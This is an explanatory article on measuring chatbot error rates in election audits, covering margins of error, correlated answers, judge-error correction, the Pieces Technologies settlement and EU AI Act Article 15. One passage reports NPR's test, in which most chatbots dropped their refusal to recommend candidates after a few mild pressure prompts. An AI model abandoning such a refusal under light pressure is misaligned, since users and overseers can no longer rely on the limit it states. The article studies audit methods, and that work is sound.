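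API access alone probably doesn't explain why Claude was wrong three times as often as ChatGPT. When Encarnación and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with the API, accuracy differed by only two to four percentage points. But they tested another company's model on other subjects, and a safeguard that sends voters to an official website could prevent many errors. Claude also did worse than ChatGPT in ISD's audit, where 64% of Claude's answers were accurate and complete. That doesn't settle the matter, because ISD used APIs for every chatbot except Meta's and acknowledges that the consumer versions may behave differently.

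OpenAI's objection appears to concern a separate test that NPR ran itself. Posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI replied that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

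That objection is fair if the test is used to estimate how often chatbots recommend candidates, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that the chatbots dropped their refusals under mild pressure. An audit that stopped after one prompt would have recorded five refusals out of five, so the result depended on the length of the conversation.

Anthropic also said that users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations in one week of September. That figure helps show how rarely the situation in NPR's test arises, but it is not relevant to the 13.9% figure, which concerns questions about how to vote.

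Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. If so, IFPG's figure for Copilot may be out of date, but measuring the change would require a new audit with the same questions and grading.

### What the margin of error covers

A large sample reduces only sampling error, though news reports often treat it as proof that a percentage is reliable. If 20% of 3,000 independent answers fail, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. For the 29% failure rate in ISD's 900 ordinary answers in English, it is about 3 points. The definition of failure matters far more here, because leaving out incomplete answers lowers the rate by 17 points.

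Fogliato and colleagues likewise warn that their confidence intervals do not account for errors by the judge or for how the researchers defined and scored each criterion. The intervals also apply only to conversations like those in the audit. Collecting more test conversations would not show how often the system deceives real users, unless the auditor had separate evidence that they resembled real conversations.

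#### Repeated questions

The usual margin of error also assumes that every answer is an independent test. Full Fact's 22 daily questions produced 1,540 answers per chatbot over ten weeks. But a chatbot that gets a question wrong on Monday will often get it wrong on Tuesday, so the second answer adds little information. The formula for judges with correlated errors also works for repeated answers:

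effective number of answers = *qm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *q* is the number of questions, *m* is how many times the auditor asks each one, and *r* is the correlation between results for the same question.

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,540 answers are equivalent to 1,540 / 35.5, or about 43 independent ones. For a failure rate of 20%, the margin of error is then about 12 points instead of 2. More days would hardly help, because 22 questions at this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 44 independent answers. An auditor would gain more by adding questions, since 1,540 answers from 44 questions asked on 35 days would be equivalent to about 86 independent ones.

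The choice of questions matters less for detecting change, because an auditor who asks the same questions each day won't mistake a harder set for a decline in the chatbot's performance.

The same problem arises when several chatbots answer the same question. ISD's 900 answers came from 150 questions, and on some of those questions almost every chatbot failed. If the correlation between chatbots' results on the same question were 0.3, the 900 answers would give only as much precision as 360 independent answers, and the margin of error around the 29% would grow from 3 percentage points to nearly 5.

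### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When a model judge or a person grades the answers, the share they flag is not the true error rate. Some errors escape them, and they flag some sound answers. An auditor who has measured both kinds of mistake can correct the rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. If it flags 10% of a chatbot's answers overall, the true error rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. Among 1,000 answers, about 67 are wrong, and the judge flags about 53 of them. It also flags about 47 of the 933 correct answers, so nearly half of its flags are mistakes.

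The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on how precisely the auditor has measured the judge's own error rates. If the auditor estimated the 5% false-alarm rate from 200 sound answers, the true value could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The corrected error rate then ranges from about 10% down to 3%, even if the audit covers thousands of answers. In that case, the auditor would learn more by having people check more of the judge's decisions than by collecting more answers.

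A single correction for the judge's errors may not suit every system. In the ASSERT study, replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude as the judge lowered GPT-5.5's pass rate by 2 points and raised Claude's by 33. An auditor who compares systems should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each system.

Rare failures are the hardest to measure when a language model grades the answers. ISD used a model to grade answers to questions containing a false or disputed claim, and reported that only 4 of 300 English answers endorsed the claim. Analysts checked 5% of the grades and estimated that the model was 92% to 100% accurate. A model that wrongly recorded an endorsement in 2% of answers would report six endorsements in 300 even if there were none. ISD's result is evidence that endorsements were uncommon, but it doesn't establish a precise rate of 1%.

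### When an audit finds no errors

An audit that finds no errors has not shown that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

highest plausible rate = 3 / *n*

An auditor who finds no errors in 100 checks can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3%, and finding none in 3,000 checks lowers that limit to about 0.1%.

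This rule shows how much evidence a very low advertised rate requires. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patient records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024 and denied any wrongdoing.

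To support the advertised rate with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. If the auditor found one severe hallucination, the number of summaries to check would rise to about 474,000. If the auditor noticed only 80% of severe hallucinations, they would have to check about 375,000 summaries and find none.

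A smaller audit that found no severe hallucinations could not have settled whether the company's claim was true. Finding none in 30,000 checks would be consistent with the advertised limit of one per 100,000, but also with one per 10,000, ten times that limit. The result would also depend on what the company counted as severe. If it counted a wrong drug dose but not a missing allergy, the reported rate could be low while the summaries remained dangerous.

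The settlement did not establish how often the software was wrong, and it included no fine. Pieces agreed that when it advertised error rates, it would disclose what they meant and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims.

### Legal duties to state accuracy

Texas relied on a law against deceptive trade practices that applies to any product. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act specifically requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their use. Providers must state their systems' accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use.

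The article sets no minimum score and doesn't mention fluency, coherence or relevance. Under it, the European Commission should encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until regulators or standards bodies specify a method for a given product, its provider has some freedom to choose the questions, the judge and the definition of an error. A provider whose system performed like the chatbots in ISD's audit might prefer to declare a rate of 12% rather than 29%.

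The duty also covers only some systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about jobs, education, credit and public benefits, and systems intended to influence how people vote. A general chatbot that answers questions about polling places would probably not be covered.

Article 15 was due to apply to the uses on that list from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.
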